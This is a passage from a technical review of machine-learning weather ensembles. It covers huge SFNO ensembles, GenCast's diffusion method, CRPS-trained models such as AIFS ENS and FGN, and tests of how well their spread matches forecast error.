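An ensemble that perturbs only the starting state has the correct spread at first, but later has too little. One that perturbs only the model starts with no spread and has too little throughout the forecast. The variances from the two sources add, so an ensemble with both has the correct spread throughout. The real ablation is less clear-cut because each member keeps the same checkpoint for the whole forecast, which makes its errors correlated from one day to the next.

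The team then tested the full 58-member system on 732 forecasts from 2020, a year they had not used for training or tuning. Its spread-error ratio was comparable to that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and approached 1 at longer range. Early in the forecast, it had too little spread in every variable shown except 500 hPa height. Its CRPS was 12 to 18 hours behind ECMWF's on four of five variables, so a five-day forecast from SFNO-BVMC was about as good as an ECMWF forecast for five and a half to five and three-quarter days. The two systems were level on the fifth variable, near-surface wind.

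### 7,424 forecasts a day

Once the 29 networks were trained, adding members took little computation. In *Huge Ensembles Part II* (2024), the same team bred 128 vectors for each network, then added and subtracted each one, which gives 29 × 128 × 2 = 7,424 members. They ran a 15-day forecast with this ensemble from each day of June, July and August 2023, the hottest summer on record at the time.

The 92 ensembles took 18,432 GPU-hours and simulated about 28,000 years of weather. Training the 29 checkpoints had taken about 119,000 GPU-hours, more than six times as much. Storage was a tighter limit than computing time, and the team kept only 12 variables, which still filled 2 petabytes. The team released the trained weights so that other researchers could regenerate any member instead of downloading it.

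They chose the size so that the most extreme members would lie about four standard deviations from the ensemble mean. In a bell-shaped distribution, the most extreme of 50 members lies a little over two standard deviations out on average. Reaching four takes about 7,000 members, and reaching five would take on the order of a million. The huge ensemble's forecasts of temperature, wind and humidity averaged over all land followed this theory closely, though forecasts at single grid points often departed from it.

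One benefit of the huge ensemble is a more precise probability. In a ten-day forecast for Shreveport, Louisiana, 10 of the 58 members in the small ensemble exceeded the threshold for extreme heat, a probability of 17 per cent. A different random draw of 58 could have given anything from about 9 to 28 per cent. In the huge ensemble, 1,340 members exceeded the threshold, a probability of 18 per cent with a range of 17.1 to 18.9. Whether someone who acts at 12 per cent would have acted on the small ensemble could therefore depend on which members it contained.

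The huge ensemble also provides examples of rare events. Kansas City had a heat index of 43 °C on 23 August 2023. In forecasts made ten days earlier, no member of ECMWF's ensemble matched both the temperature and the humidity, but some members of the huge ensemble did. Other members of the huge ensemble predicted a hotter, drier heatwave or no heatwave. Researchers can compare these groups to learn what weather pattern produced each outcome.

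Little of this shows up in ordinary scores. The CRPS improved by less than 5 per cent between 58 and 7,424 members, and a perfect ensemble would gain only 1.7 per cent from the same increase. A version of the CRPS that uses only the members above the extreme threshold, and only cases when the extreme happened, improved by about 20 per cent. This version can reward a forecaster who predicts too many extremes, although Mahesh and colleagues found no sign of this in the other scores. It also often compares a handful of members from the small ensemble with hundreds from the large one, and the ordinary CRPS penalises ten perfect members by 10 per cent for their number alone. Much of the gain may therefore come from sample size, which is a real benefit but doesn't show whether the network's tails are right.

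A better test of the tails is to count how often observations fall outside the ensemble's range. Risser, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023*, found that 5.8 per cent of observed land temperatures fell outside the range of ECMWF's 50 members and 0.6 per cent outside the range of the 7,424-member machine learning ensemble. If both ensembles were reliable, those figures would be 3.9 and 0.03 per cent. About 20 times as many observations fell outside the larger ensemble as should have, so it is overconfident at the very edge of its range or biased in some places.

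### Research built on the huge ensemble

*Huge ensembles – Part 1* and *Part 2* appeared in *Geoscientific Model Development* in September 2025. Two papers from 2026 use the archive to study extremes.

Risser and colleagues asked whether statistics could replace the extra members. They fitted the generalised extreme value distribution, which theory predicts for the maxima of large samples, to the hottest temperatures in 58 members and extrapolated to the 99.9th percentile. On average the estimate was about 0.25 °C cooler than the value from all 7,424 members, but in some places it was 4 °C too cool. The 95 per cent uncertainty ranges were 2.7 °C wide on average and contained the huge ensemble's value over 91.7 per cent of the land.

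The same extrapolation from ECMWF's ensemble fell short of the huge ensemble over 30.6 per cent of the land. The study presents this shortfall as heat that conventional forecasts miss, but some of it probably comes from a difference in the two models' average temperatures. When the researchers compared 58 learned members with ECMWF's 50, the distributions were statistically indistinguishable over only 22 per cent of the land. After they subtracted each ensemble's mean, that share rose to 97 per cent. The learned model also receives no information about soil moisture, which strongly affects summer heat.

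Zeba, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Anomalous Diffusion of Tropical Cyclones Observed in Huge Ensembles of Hindcasts*, followed 34 cyclones through thousands of alternative tracks each. In ordinary diffusion, the variance of a storm's position grows in proportion to time. In the huge ensemble it grew faster, and for some storms it grew nearly in proportion to the square of time, as it would if each member's storm kept moving in its own direction. The study concludes that track forecasts are appreciably more uncertain than earlier estimates suggested. That conclusion depends on the ensemble having the right spread for cyclone tracks in particular, whereas the 2024 papers checked the ensemble's spread-error ratio as a global average.

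### Four different models and 1,200 cyclone forecasts

A forecaster can build an ensemble from existing AI models without retraining them. DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts*, did this with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two versions of FourCastNet. They ran more than 1,200 forecasts of northern-hemisphere cyclones between May and November 2023. All four models started from the same American analysis, so every difference between their forecasts came from the networks.

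The researchers measured spread as the average distance of each model's forecast from the four-model mean, and compared it with the spread of four operational models. The AI models' spread was only a little smaller for track, but less than half as large for intensity, meaning maximum wind speed. Large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and learned models handle those well. Intensity depends much more on thunderstorms and on heat from the sea, at scales that the networks smooth out.

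The small intensity spread was especially misleading because the models made the same mistake. Before any correction, their wind forecasts were off by about 40 knots (21 metres per second) after three days, and nearly all were too weak. DeMaria and colleagues suggest two causes. All four models trained on ERA5, which underestimates the strongest winds, and the double penalty for misplaced storms favours weaker ones. They checked the second cause with an idealised vortex, moving it 15 kilometres every six hours and choosing the wind speed that minimised the squared difference from the original. The vortex weakened and widened much as the storms in the AI forecasts did, though more slowly at first.

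The track result is more encouraging. Adding all four AI models to the average of operational models that American forecasters use cut the five-day track error by 11 per cent. Averaging helps most when errors are independent, so the AI models must have made partly different mistakes from the physics-based ones. But the study did not test whether the four tracks were further apart when their average had a larger error. A user would need to know this before using the spread to estimate forecast uncertainty.

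### When the networks are wrong together

Suppose each network's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and a fraction $\rho$ of that variance comes from an error that all the networks share. The ensemble variance then contains only the part that differs, while averaging $M$ networks removes only that part from the error:

$$\text{spread}^2 = (1-\rho)\,\sigma^2, \qquad \text{error}^2 = \rho\,\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{M}$$

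As the number of networks grows, the ratio of spread to error approaches $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/\rho}$. This limit is 1 when $\rho$ is 0.5, 0.82 when $\rho$ is 0.6 and 0.5 when $\rho$ is 0.8. Adding more networks cannot raise the ratio above this limit.

Members of a reliable ensemble share some of their error. The truth is as far from the centre of the distribution as a typical member is, and the truth's distance from the centre is part of every member's error. Half the error variance is therefore common to all members, and an ensemble is overconfident only when the shared fraction is larger than that.

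Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, compared ten AI models of very different designs on 30 dates. Their "error consensus ratio", the share of the error in 500 hPa height that the models have in common, rose from about 0.50 on day one to 0.60 on day five. They emphasise that most of the error is shared. But if the ratio is treated as $\rho$, 0.50 is ideal, and 0.60 gives ten models a spread-skill ratio of about 0.83. This shortfall in spread is noticeable, but no worse than in many perturbed ensembles.

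The figure for a real forecast is probably less favourable, because Garg and colleagues started every model from ERA5 and also scored it against ERA5, so errors in ERA5 itself did not count. In a real forecast, all the networks would share the analysis error, which is why a multi-checkpoint ensemble also needs perturbed starting states. The scores of SFNO-BVMC have the same limitation.

Checkpoints of one network have more in common than ten different models do, because they share an architecture and a loss function as well as a training archive. The huge ensemble runs 256 members from each checkpoint, so its 7,424 members contain only 29 samples of model uncertainty. If all 29 checkpoints underestimate a kind of event, running more members from them will not reveal the bias. This is most likely to happen with record-breaking weather. Garg and colleagues derived a bound under which data-driven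 models underestimate records by more as the margin over the old record grows, and they found a matching bias in heatwaves and cold spells.

Still, disagreement between checkpoints is of some use in estimating forecast uncertainty. Mahesh and colleagues compared forecast probabilities of unusually hot weather in summer 2023 with how often it occurred, and found SFNO-BVMC about as reliable as ECMWF's ensemble five and ten days ahead. At ten days, SFNO-BVMC was overconfident in the rare cases when it gave a high probability of extreme wind or cold.

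Developers have since built ensembles from several copies of networks that generate their own spread. Google DeepMind's FGN uses four independently trained networks, each of which produces 14 members of a 56-member ensemble by drawing random noise. The extra copies may add little. In *Sonny-ENS*, Cheon (2026) found that using one noise-driven network instead of three worsened the CRPS by only 0.8 per cent, while using a smaller network worsened it by 5.2 per cent. Cheon's three copies came from the same parent network and differed only in their final training, so they are probably more alike than copies trained from scratch. Risser and colleagues recommend that future huge ensembles use models trained as ensembles from the start.

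## Models trained to generate their own spread

An ensemble built from perturbed initial conditions or several checkpoints gets its spread from those ingredients, and the developer can only tune it afterwards. A probabilistic network learns from the archive how much its random input should change the forecast. Google DeepMind's GenCast does this by diffusion, which turns random noise into a weather map through many small corrections. AIFS ENS, FGN, FourCastNet 3 and the ensemble version of NeuralGCM use a less compute-intensive method, in which the network produces a few members at a time and is trained on the CRPS of that small ensemble.

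### Diffusion: from noise to a weather map

GenCast forecasts 12 hours at a time. For each ensemble member, it starts from a map of random numbers and uses the two latest states of the atmosphere to refine it into the change over the next 12 hours. The earlier state adds information that the 84 maps of the latest state leave out, and *GenCast* reports better forecasts with two states than with one. The network generates the change in units that give a typical change of each variable a size of 1. Adding this change to the latest state gives the forecast.

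For training, the developers took a real change $Z$ from ERA5, added random noise $n$ of strength $\sigma$, and trained a network $D$ to recover the original from the noisy version. The loss is the squared error of that attempt:

$$E\left[\lambda(\sigma)\,\big\|D(Z+n;\;X^{t-1},X^{t-2},\sigma)-Z\big\|^2\right]$$

Here $X^{t-1}$ and $X^{t-2}$ are the two latest states, and $\lambda(\sigma)$ is a weight that balances the different noise strengths, which range from 0.02 to 88. At the lowest strengths the network only has to remove faint noise, but at the highest the noisy map is useless and the network must estimate the change from the two states alone.

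Minimising squared error pushes a network towards the average outcome, which makes deterministic forecasts too smooth. Diffusion models avoid this by estimating the average repeatedly as the noise weakens. Suppose again that similar starting states led to 10 °C half the time and 20 °C the other half, and that the noisy value is 18 °C. The estimate with the lowest squared error depends on how strong the noise is.

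| Noise strength (°C) | 10 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate (°C) | 15.7 | 17.7 | 19.7 | 20.0 |

When the noise is strong, 18 could easily have come from either outcome, so the best estimate is close to the average, but when the noise is weak, it can only have come from 20.

GenCast starts each forecast from pure noise. It estimates the clean value, moves part of the way towards that estimate, lowers the noise strength and repeats. If a temperature is equally likely to be 10 °C or 20 °C, the first corrections bring the value towards 15 °C. Later ones pull it to 10 or 20, depending on which side of 15 it is on. The starting noise determines the side, so about half the members finish at each temperature and none at 15.

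GenCast needs many network passes to produce a forecast. It uses 20 correction steps for each 12 hours of weather, and all but the last need two passes, for a total of 39. A 15-day forecast therefore takes 1,170 passes, or about 8 minutes on one of Google's TPU v5 chips. GenCast was also trained only on single 12-hour steps, never on its own output. Training over a rollout would require backpropagation through dozens of passes for every step of the forecast.

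### Training on the score of a small ensemble

ECMWF's first learned ensemble also used diffusion. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes the method the centre adopted instead. During training, the network runs several times from the same ERA5 state with different random numbers, and the loss compares the resulting forecasts with the single analysis for the forecast time.

The noise enters through the network's normalisation layers. These layers rescale the numbers inside the network to a standard size, then multiply them by a learned factor and add a learned offset. In AIFS-CRPS, a small extra network computes the factor and offset from random numbers, which are drawn afresh for each internal grid point, ensemble member and forecast step. The noise therefore changes how the network processes the weather but not its input. Nobody specifies how strong the effect should be.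 ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* says the model "learns to shape this noise" into the uncertainty of the coming weather.

The loss is the almost fair CRPS, a blend of 95 per cent fair CRPS and 5 per cent ordinary CRPS. For $M$ members $x_j$, an outcome $y$ and a fair share $\alpha$, it is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}|x_j-y|\;-\;\frac{M-1+\alpha}{2M^2(M-1)}\sum_{j}\sum_{k}|x_j-x_k|$$

The first term pulls the members towards the outcome, and the second pushes them apart. The table covers the earlier case of 10 or 20 °C, with two members that draw their values independently. Its entries are averages in °C over both outcomes and all draws, with $\alpha = 1$.

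| Each member forecasts | Distance from the outcome | Half the distance between members | Fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 15 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 12.5 or 17.5 | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 10 or 20 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 or 25 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The first three forecasts are equally far from the outcome on average, so only the second term separates them, and it lowers the score most for the forecast with the most spread. Spreading the members beyond 10 and 20 adds twice as much to the first term as the second term subtracts. The true distribution therefore scores lowest. With $\alpha = 0.95$, the four scores are, in order, 5, 3.78, 2.56 and 5.13. Each training example contains only one of the two outcomes, but similar starting states in the archive lead sometimes to one and sometimes to the other, and training averages over them.

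With so few members, the choice between the ordinary and the fair score matters a great deal. Suppose the ensemble mean has bell-shaped errors of typical size 1 and the network can produce any spread $r$. Let $f$ be the second term's size relative to its fair value. The expected loss is then lowest at

$$r = \frac{f}{\sqrt{2-f^2}}$$

| Training score | Members | $f$ | Spread that training favours |
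|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CRPS | 2 | 0.5 | 38% of the correct value |
| Ordinary CRPS | 16 | 0.94 | 89% |
| Almost fair, α = 0.95 | 2 | 0.975 | 95% |
| Almost fair, α = 0.95 | 4 | 0.99 | 98% |
| Fair CRPS | Any | 1 | 100% |

Training on pairs of members with the ordinary score would produce a badly underdispersive model. The almost fair score reduces the spread by about 5 per cent but protects against a flaw in the fair score, which cannot constrain one member when all the others match the outcome. If the outcome is 13 °C and the two members are at 13 and 60 °C, the error and spread terms are both 23.5 °C and the fair score is zero. The two-member fair score is zero whenever the outcome lies between the members. A wild member still worsens the average score over many outcomes, but that training step does not correct it. The almost fair score for the members at 13 and 60 °C is 0.59 °C,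 which is small but enough to give the optimiser a direction. Lang and colleagues add that networks usually train with low-precision arithmetic, which makes exact ties more likely.

In practice, the flaw seems to be more serious for some models than for others. Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) found in *FourCastNet 3* that the fair score occasionally made training unstable, but only in its early stages. They began with the ordinary score and 16 members, which limits the loss of spread, and later switched to the fair score with two members and then four. Alet and colleagues trained FGN on the fully fair score with two members.

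Two members are enough for training because the fair score is correct on average at any ensemble size. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023) explain in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* why another date is a better use of computing than a third member. More members reduce the randomness that comes from the forecasts, but each date has only one outcome, so only a new date adds another. Lang and colleagues used four members on a one-degree grid but two on the quarter-degree grid, to save computing. For the operational AIFS ENS, Lang and Magnusson report two training members, while ECMWF's user guide lists four.

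Each forecast step now takes only one network pass, which also makes it practical to train over rollouts. Lang and colleagues trained on rollouts of up to three days, and Kochkov and colleagues on rollouts of up to five. Training on long rollouts smooths the forecasts of a deterministic network, but it does not smooth these forecasts because the ensemble members can take different outcomes.

FGN also runs faster than GenCast, making a 15-day forecast in 60 passes and just under a minute on a TPU chip, compared with GenCast's 8 minutes. It does so even though each FGN network has about three times as many weights and makes twice as many forecast steps. Lang and Magnusson report that AIFS-CRPS was also more accurate than diffusion models in tests.

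### Where the noise goes in

The models differ mainly in the form of their random input and in what the loss compares.

| Model | Random input | Where it enters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | A full set of maps with nearly independent values | The starting point that the network refines | Squared error of the denoised map |
| AIFS ENS | Independent numbers at each point of a 110-kilometre internal grid | Normalisation layers | Almost fair CRPS at grid points |
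| FGN | 32 numbers shared by the whole globe | Normalisation layers | Fair CRPS at grid points |
| FourCastNet 3 | 8 smooth maps that change gradually | Every processing block | CRPS at grid points and for waves of every length |
| NeuralGCM (ensemble) | 20 smooth maps, 10 of them used only at the start | The conversion of the starting state, and the learned physics | Fair CRPS at grid points and for waves longer than about 500 kilometres |

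FGN, which Google uses in WeatherNext 2, has the smallest random input. Alet and colleagues draw one vector $z$ of 32 random numbers for each member and each six-hour step, and feed the same vector to the normalisation layers at every location. They describe this as a perturbation of the network's weights:

$$\theta = \theta^* + \Delta z$$

where $\theta^*$ holds the central weights and the learned matrix $\Delta$ turns the 32 numbers into a change of weights. Each step of each member thus runs a slightly different network, much as ECMWF's SPP scheme gives each member slightly different physics. The model's four separately trained copies add the uncertainty about the central weights. Training copies separately has its own hazard. One of them produced unstable rollouts, which the team noticed from the energy spectra of its forecasts for the validation year, and they replaced it with a copy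 trained from a different random start.

FourCastNet 3 uses random maps that are correlated in space and time. Like NeuralGCM, it follows a method that ECMWF devised for the random patterns in its physics-based ensemble. Each map fades out below a certain wavelength, which is about 200 kilometres in the finest map and roughly doubles from one map to the next, up to the size of the planet in the smoothest. At each six-hour step the new map is 0.37 times the old one plus fresh noise, so about 2 per cent of a pattern is left after a day. The network therefore does not have to build large-scale randomness from independent random numbers. In the last stage of training, Bonev and colleagues gave the ensemble members noise in pairs with opposite signs. This improved the forecasts, probably because the direct effects of the noise cancel in the ensemble mean.

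NeuralGCM differs from the other models in this section because a solver for the equations of fluid motion computes the large-scale flow. Every 30 minutes, a neural network computes how clouds, radiation and other unresolved processes change the wind, temperature and moisture in each vertical column of air. Its inputs include ten random maps. If the noise makes a column slightly warmer, for example, the solver then computes the effect on the surrounding air. Of all the learned designs, this is the closest to ECMWF's random physics.

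Kochkov and colleagues let training adjust the size and duration of NeuralGCM's random patterns, which initially ranged from 85 to 10,000 kilometres and from 30 minutes to 60 hours. Most barely changed, but a few became constant in space or time, and the researchers interpret these as random model parameters. A pattern that is constant in time acts like a setting that an ensemble member keeps for its whole forecast.

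The ten maps used at the start have worked less well. Chen and colleagues found that the differences between members in the first output had almost equal energy at all wavelengths below about 400 kilometres, as in white noise. Real analysis errors at those scales should follow the balance between wind and pressure. This mismatch probably helps explain why NeuralGCM's small-scale spread shrinks in the first hours.

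### Coherent maps from a point-by-point score

When the CRPS is computed separately at each grid point, shuffling the ensemble members' values independently at each point leaves the score unchanged, even though it turns coherent weather maps into patchworks. FGN and AIFS ENS are trained only on this score, yet both produce coherent maps.

A loss that scores each location separately does not determine how forecasts should vary together across locations, so this depends on the network's design. For example, two neighbouring towns might have a 50 per cent chance of rain in both and a 50 per cent chance of rain in neither. A network that used a separate random number for each town could give both the correct 50 per cent and score perfectly, but half of its members would have rain in only one town. If it used one random number for both towns, with rain in both when the number is positive, it would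 score just as well and every member would be realistic. But it would also score perfectly if it put rain in the first town when the number is positive and in the second when it is negative, although every member would then have rain in only one town.

FGN uses the same weights and the same 32 random numbers at every location. It will therefore respond to the noise in similar ways at two neighbouring towns with similar weather, since responding in opposite ways would mean producing opposite outputs from nearly identical inputs. Alet and colleagues similarly speculate that, with 87 million output values and only 32 random numbers, the easiest way to get every location right may be to get the relationships between locations right as well. They say this is an intuition, not a guarantee.

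Their evidence for this is good, though. They scored the forecasts after averaging them over areas between 120 and 3,828 kilometres wide, a test that a patchwork forecast would fail. They also tested a stripped-down FGN, a single network of GenCast's size with the same 12-hour step and no training on rollouts. It still generally beat GenCast, whose training targets whole maps.

AIFS ENS lacks the shared vector, since every point of its internal grid gets its own random numbers. But the noise enters a stack of 16 layers that pass information between points, so each output value depends on random numbers from a wide area. Training on rollouts probably also helps keep the fields coherent, because a patchy field might score well after six hours but would be a poor starting point for the next 66 hours.

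A point-by-point loss can also tie together places that should vary separately. If the network responded linearly to its 32 random numbers, an ensemble after one step could vary in only 32 independent patterns. The atmosphere usually has more than 32 unrelated storms, showers and fronts at any time. The network is not linear and receives 32 new numbers at each step, so the limit is not strict. Still, Alet and colleagues found faint honeycomb patterns matching the network's mesh in some FGN forecasts, most visibly in humidity high in the atmosphere. They suspect that the shared noise imposes false local correlations and suggest trying a slightly longer noise vector.

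FourCastNet 3 and NeuralGCM encourage coherence through both their design and their losses, which also apply the CRPS to the strength of each wave on the sphere. In the two-town case, this amounts to scoring the sum and difference of the two rainfalls. If a wet town gets 10 millimetres, the real sum is always 0 or 20 and the real difference is always 0. The sum is 10 half the time with separate random numbers and every time with the absurd rule, so both of the wrong networks now get a worse score.

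Kochkov and colleagues found the long waves critical for good forecasts. They left out waves shorter than about 500 kilometres because their fluid solver filters these for stability. Bonev and colleagues included every wavelength, which should keep the small scales realistic too. Even so, a score that takes the waves one at a time does not test whether they line up in the same place, as many must to form a sharp front. Only the grid-point part of the loss constrains this alignment, and only indirectly.

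Diffusion models produce coherent forecasts differently, although their squared error is also summed over separate points. GenCast estimates the clean value at each point from the noisy values at all points. If the noisy map suggests rain in one town, the best estimate of rain in the other rises too, and over the following corrections both towns become wet together.

### What the noise stands for

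All these networks train on analyses rather than the true state of the atmosphere. Each analysis corrects a short-range forecast with new observations. The network doesn't receive those observations as input, so the correction is effectively random to it, and the noise has to reproduce it. Corrections are large where the forecast was poor, and errors in the previous analysis are one cause of poor forecasts. The learned noise therefore includes part of the uncertainty in the starting state, even though the members in training all start from the same analysis.

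An idealised calculation shows the size of this effect. Suppose each step multiplies a difference between two states by 1.5, unresolved processes add a variance of 0.5, and the analysis error has a variance of 1. A forecast one step ahead then has an error variance of 1.5² × 1 + 0.5 = 2.75. New observations reduce it to 1, and if the assimilation weights them optimally, the corrections have a variance of 2.75 − 1 = 1.75. A perfectly trained network adds random jumps with that variance at every step. The table compares its spread with the error of the best possible forecast, measured against the true state.

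| Steps ahead | Forecast error | Spread, all members start from the analysis | Spread, starts perturbed by a full analysis error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.66 | 1.32 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 2.38 | 3.28 |
| 4 | 5.96 | 5.87 | 7.75 |

If the initial conditions are not perturbed, the ensemble spread is too small at first and nearly right after four steps. The remaining gap is the error of the verifying analysis, so the spread would be exactly right at every step if the forecasts were verified against analyses, which most studies use as the truth. Perturbing the initial conditions as well counts the same uncertainty twice and makes the spread about 30 per cent too large. This double counting may have contributed to the excess spread in the first version of AIFS ENS, which Lang and Magnusson attribute to the size of its initial perturbations.

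ERA5 takes in observations in 12-hour blocks, from 21 to 09 UTC and from 09 to 21 UTC. A step from 00 to 06 UTC stays within one block and involves no new correction, whereas a step from 06 to 12 UTC crosses into the next. *GenCast* notes that outcomes are less dispersed for steps within a block, and gives this as a reason for the model's 12-hour step, which always crosses into a new one. AIFS ENS, FGN and FourCastNet 3 take six-hour steps, so they train on both kinds. They could in principle tell them apart, because their inputs include the time of day or the height of the sun. Lang and colleagues also gave AIFS-CRPS a marker for whether its input is an analysis or its own earlier output, so the model can respond to noise differently in the first step of a forecast than in later ones.

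The learned noise can only reflect how good analyses usually are in a given kind of weather. The training data begin in 1979 or 1980, when satellites observed much less than they do now, so the early corrections were probably larger than today's. The last stage of training used ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 onwards for AIFS ENS and FGN, and ERA5 from 2012 to 2016 for FourCastNet 3, which should reduce the mismatch. But the input does not show how well observations covered a particular storm. An ensemble of data assimilations carries that information, and starting the members from one improved GenCast's forecasts beyond the shortest lead times. Adding artificial noise to those starting states made the forecasts worse at all but the smallest amplitudes.

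## How well learned ensembles represent uncertainty

Probabilistic training fits a network's ensemble spread to its errors on the training archive. The spread may not match the errors in later years, in record heat or at some spatial scales. Researchers have tested all three cases, usually by comparing learned ensembles with IFS ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

### Developers' scores and an outside check

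GenCast's developers compared its 50-member forecasts for 2019, a year kept out of the training data, with IFS ENS on 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time. GenCast had the better CRPS on about 97 per cent of them, and its spread-skill ratio was usually close to 1, like that of IFS ENS. Alet and colleagues later reported that FGN beat GenCast on 99.9 per cent of the combinations they scored. Bonev and colleagues reported that FourCastNet 3 beat IFS ENS and roughly matched GenCast, while running at least eight times as fast as either.

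In these comparisons, developers usually score each system against the analysis it starts from, which is ERA5 for many learned models and ECMWF's operational analysis for IFS ENS. This avoids penalising a system for differences between the two analyses, but it means the systems are scored against slightly different targets.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, removed that difference. They tested the operational versions of GenCast and FGN on near-surface temperature over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. Every system started from ECMWF's operational analyses, and the researchers verified all of them against those analyses. They also included a statistically corrected version of IFS ENS, because weather services rarely issue raw output. The correction, called ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), replaces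 the ensemble with a normal distribution whose mean and variance are

$$\mu = a + b\,m + \text{seasonal terms}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \gamma + \delta s^2$$

where $m$ and $s^2$ are the ensemble's mean and variance. Wessel and colleagues fitted the other coefficients separately for each grid cell and lead time, using forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The constant $a$ removes a bias, $\gamma$ adds spread that the ensemble always lacks, and $\delta$ lets the variance follow the day's spread.

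At three days, CRPS was better than that of raw IFS ENS by 25 per cent for FGN, 17 per cent for GenCast and 14 per cent for the EMOS version. Raw IFS ENS had much too little spread for this variable, with a spread-skill ratio of 0.65 to 0.7 at short range and about 0.88 at five days. The other three were close to reliable. The two learned ensembles also did better on the energy score, which compares whole maps instead of single points.

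Wessel and colleagues then grouped the forecasts by their spread. In FGN, spread matched error in every group. In GenCast, spread was slightly too small in the forecasts where it was largest. Nobody had run this test on ensembles made by perturbing deterministic networks. The results are good evidence that spread in these two models can distinguish more predictable situations from less predictable ones, although some of the agreement probably comes from places where temperature is always hard to forecast.

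The benchmark, IFS ENS, has also improved since 2022, when it ran on a coarser grid. An upgrade in November 2024 improved its upper-air scores more than any other since 2011.

### AIFS ENS in daily use

Before launching version 1 of AIFS ENS in July 2025, ECMWF scored it on twice-daily forecasts from March 2024 to February 2025. Lang and Magnusson report gains over IFS ENS of up to 25 per cent, due to both smaller biases and smaller random errors. In *Forecast performance 2025*, Haiden and Chevallier report that medium-range error typically fell by 5 to 15 per cent. The table combines the two accounts.

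| Forecast | Better system |
|---|---|
| Wind, temperature and height in most of the atmosphere | AIFS ENS |
| Temperature at 100 hPa, about 16 kilometres up | IFS ENS |
| Near-surface temperature at weather stations | AIFS ENS, at all lead times |
| 24-hour rain and snow at weather stations | AIFS ENS, in the first half of the 15 days |
| 10-metre wind at weather stations | IFS ENS |
| Position of tropical cyclones | AIFS |
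| Intensity of tropical cyclones | IFS |

For rain and snow, the gain of about 10 per cent is worth half a day to a day of lead time.

During Storm Hans in April 2025, up to 446 millimetres of rain and snow fell on the southern Alps in 24 hours. AIFS ENS and IFS ENS both gave early warning of a possible extreme event but underestimated the amounts. AIFS ENS underestimated them more, which shows the effect of its coarser grid, since an average over a 31-kilometre cell cannot reach the peak that one rain gauge records. AIFS ENS did better in a heatwave in France two weeks later. It forecast higher temperatures than IFS ENS from about seven days ahead, and IFS ENS was still too cool even 24 hours ahead.

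Version 1 also had faults that added spread unrelated to real forecast uncertainty. After day seven, it sometimes produced unrealistic cold in high mountains and around the Red Sea, and developed odd pressure values near complex terrain. The starting perturbations it took from IFS ENS probably gave it too much spread aloft.

ECMWF replaced it with version 2 on 12 May 2026. Version 2 drops those perturbations and uses a different training loss. The previous loss, the almost fair CRPS, compared members with the analysis only point by point. The new multi-scale loss also compares them at coarser scales, so it constrains how neighbouring places vary together. Version 2 also limits some variables to physically possible values, adds a level at 10 hPa, and forecasts ocean waves and snow cover.

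ECMWF had to launch version 2 of AIFS ENS on the same day as a new version of the IFS, because version 1 lost accuracy when it started from the new IFS analyses. The last stage of training for version 2 used analyses from 2018 to 2024, including test data from the new IFS. The published scores of a learned ensemble therefore hold only while the analyses resemble those it was trained on. The outside tests of AIFS ENS described below all used version 1.

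### Weather stations and the Indian monsoon

Station observations are a harder test than analyses because a station measures the weather at one place rather than the average over a grid cell. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared 10-metre wind forecasts with observations at 9,246 stations worldwide. They collected operational forecasts from July to November 2025, fitted statistical corrections over a sliding 60-day window, and scored the forecasts for the last 79 days.

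The raw AIFS ENS forecasts were about 4 per cent worse than those of IFS ENS on the CRPS at every lead time out to 15 days. Both ensembles had far too little spread, especially in the first days, and both did worse than a simple baseline made from the latest 50 wind observations at each station. A large part of the error evidently came from the mismatch between grid cell and station, which better forecasts of the day's weather would not remove.

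EMOS removed most of the difference between the two ensembles. After correction, IFS ENS kept a statistically significant lead only up to day four and on day 15. AIFS ENS was very slightly ahead from day five to day 12, but not significantly. Beyond day four, the two ensembles therefore contained about the same information about the coming wind, and the gap before correction came from errors in bias and spread that a simple formula can correct.

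Kocsis and Baran note that Lang and colleagues, by contrast, found the learned ensemble better for wind at stations in the tropics and the northern extratropics between February and September 2024. ECMWF's technical advisory committee, which represents its member states, also reported in October 2025 that AIFS forecast 10-metre wind better than the IFS, especially over Europe and flat ground. Differences in stations and season probably explain part of the disagreement. The November 2024 upgrade may explain more, because it cut the number of large wind errors in IFS ENS by about 10 per cent in the northern extratropics, making IFS ENS harder to beat in 2025 than in 2024.

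Version 1 of AIFS ENS had too much spread in the upper air and too little in the wind at weather stations, so no single adjustment to the noise could correct both.

*MAUSAM* (Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri, 2025) compared seven learned models with 458 weather stations, rain gauges and satellite images in India, concentrating on the monsoon. Errors were 15 to 45 per cent larger against the stations than against ERA5, on which most of the models had trained. Nearly all the forecasts were single forecasts, not ensembles, so the study mainly tests accuracy. But larger errors also lower an ensemble's spread-skill ratio. If an ensemble's spread exactly matches its error against ERA5, and its error against stations is 30 per cent larger, its ratio at the stations is 1/1.3, or 0.77.

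In day-ahead forecasts for four regions, GraphCast, AIFS and GenCast forecast light rain too often and heavy rain too seldom. AIFS came closest to the observed frequency of the heaviest rain. Rain gauges miss some rain in strong wind, so some of the excess light rain may not be a model error.

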